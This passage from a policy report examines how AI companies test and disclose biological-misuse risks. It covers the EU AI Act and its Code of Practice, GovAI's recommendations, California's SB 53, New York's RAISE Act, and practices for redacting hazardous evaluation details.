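Outside evaluators have also supplied some of the missing details. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio said that it had tested two early versions with the biological filters off, and gave the dates of its access.

OpenAI has not explained why TroubleshootingBench may be nearly saturated when GPT-6 Astra scored only 48 percent on it. In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* still found no agreed way to compare safeguards. The best system cards now contain more useful information, but this helps readers less when they compare companies, because each company still decides what to report and how.

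### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to CMS's *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?* (2025). Companies that provide the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce risks, including biological ones.

The Act sets out these duties in general terms. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which is voluntary, explains how companies can meet them. Companies can rely on its safety and security chapter for this purpose, but the chapter states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that signs the code agrees to assess systemic risks continuously, before and after release.

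METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template for companies that want to follow the code. A company using it would arrange independent outside assessments, report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on their severity, and review its framework at least once a year. It would publish summaries of its framework and model reports where necessary. The template also covers the qualifications of the people who run evaluations and the resources they need. These provisions go further than STREAM because they concern the quality of the testing as well as the reporting.

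In its October 2026 review, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, GovAI finds that companies still have considerable freedom over how they test for biological risk and what they tell the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models. Results are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Companies give less consistent attention to versions for trusted users than to the standard public release. The AI Office also has little information about how companies monitor and respond to new biological findings before and after release.

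GovAI makes nine recommendations and identifies five priorities:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted-access versions;
- set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release;
- report how well safeguards work and how well they withstand attempts at biological misuse;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- report biological uplift in a standard format.

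OpenAI ran its usual biology tests on GPT-Rosalind-6, its model for approved scientists. The first priority is to also test what an approved user could obtain through looser filters and whether the vetting would keep out people who shouldn't have access. The existing results don't show either, and both affect the risk even if the underlying model is no more capable than the public one.

A standard format for reporting uplift would help because published trials measure it in different ways. If every company published participants' scores with and without a model, the number of participants and the margin of error, readers could calculate uplift as either a ratio or a difference.

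Some of GovAI's recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the code. The Office is also paying for new tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the Office had chosen it to develop biological evaluations as part of a consortium led by the non-profit FAR.AI. GovAI and Nemesys Insights, one of the two firms behind the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, are also members. The consortium gives the Office expertise it would struggle to build alone. But SecureBio and GovAI also helped write the STREAM reporting standard, so a few organisations now shape the tests, the standard and the advice to the regulator, and an oversight they share could affect all three.

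These rules may not cover specialised biological AI models. CMS reports an argument that the Commission's guidelines focus on models that generate language and other media, even though the Act emphasises biosecurity. If so, a company might have to assess a chatbot that can help rebuild a biological tool without having to assess the tool itself.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), traces key elements of the act to a report by a California expert group. New York's governor signed the final amendment to the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and the law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

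New York lawmakers replaced much of the RAISE Act's original text with text from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
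| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
| New model | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results by release | Same |
| Outside evaluators | Disclose how far they were involved | Same |
| Serious incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Report within 24 hours | Same |

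The California law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes a model that provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon. It excludes information publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. An uplift trial similarly measures only what a model adds to existing resources. But a developer might argue that every fact in a model's answer is already online, even if a novice would need months to find and combine those facts.

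Neither law names a biological test that a developer must run. A large developer has to explain how it sets and assesses its own thresholds, then follow its own framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) notes that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A short summary of results might therefore satisfy the law while omitting most of STREAM's items. A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information.

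Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban could matter more than the list of what developers must publish. A developer that published only its most reassuring score, knowing that a fairer calculation gave a worrying one, might be misleading the public even if that score was accurate.

Checking compliance is harder. The California committee records that lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but its criticism is fair. The law requires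 developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to involve any.

New York will have somewhat stronger enforcement powers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to follow a published framework. Enforcing these frameworks makes them more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less or use vaguer language.

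The two laws' incident reporting rules would not cover most of the changes found by repeating safeguard tests. If a model's refusal rate dropped from 88 to 80 percent and nobody was harmed, the drop alone would not meet either law's definition of a critical safety incident. The developer would have to publish a new report if it had substantially modified the model, but it is unclear whether adjusting a separate filter would count as a substantial modification. GovAI's second priority, monitoring and escalation after release, addresses this gap.

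The United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models before release or requiring outside audits, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill from September 2026 that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Federal review could be much stricter than disclosure, but if the final bill left out public reporting, the public could lose information that states now require.

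### What to withhold, and how to say so

Companies have good reasons to keep some details private. Besides the risks of publishing test questions, a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard could help someone else do the same. Companies may also want to keep their best prompting methods from competitors for commercial reasons.

Withholding information also creates safety risks. Outsiders can't find mistakes in methods they can't see, and governments may prepare too late for a capability that a company describes only vaguely. Too little detail can also make the results of a weak test look alarming, which could lead to unnecessary restrictions on useful research.

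Safety concerns explain only some of the omissions from model reports. Companies could publish the number of runs, the size of the expert group, the margin of error and the range of possible scores without revealing any biology. Epoch AI accepts that companies need to protect some information, but points out that they often leave out harmless details too. A company should have to justify each omission separately, because the danger of publishing a test question is no reason to leave out the margin of error.

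STREAM lets a developer remove a hazardous detail without losing credit if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, has seen it and provides a statement for the report. When a report includes example questions, McCaslin and colleagues recommend removing the dangerous parts but leaving enough to show how complex the task is. Their illustration marks each removed passage and gives its general subject and approximate length, with a note on how difficult the question is compared with the rest of the test. Readers can then see whether a good answer required one fact or a long sequence of steps, without learning the steps. Even general labels can reveal something, so a specialist should check the redacted version before publication.

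SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers remove information from the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years.

A developer could meet both standards in a few sentences. For a private test, it could say that it withheld the scores for individual topics because they would show where the model was most useful to an attacker. It could also say that these topics covered a third of the questions, and that a named government institute had read the full results and agreed that the omission did not change the overall conclusion. SecureBio already discloses whether omissions from its reports affect their conclusions.

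An outside statement of this kind gives readers some assurance when the model is released, whereas a stored original helps only if somebody investigates later. The amount of assurance depends on what the outside body could examine. If it saw only the redacted passages, it could confirm that they were hazardous, but not that the developer had chosen a suitable test or run it properly.
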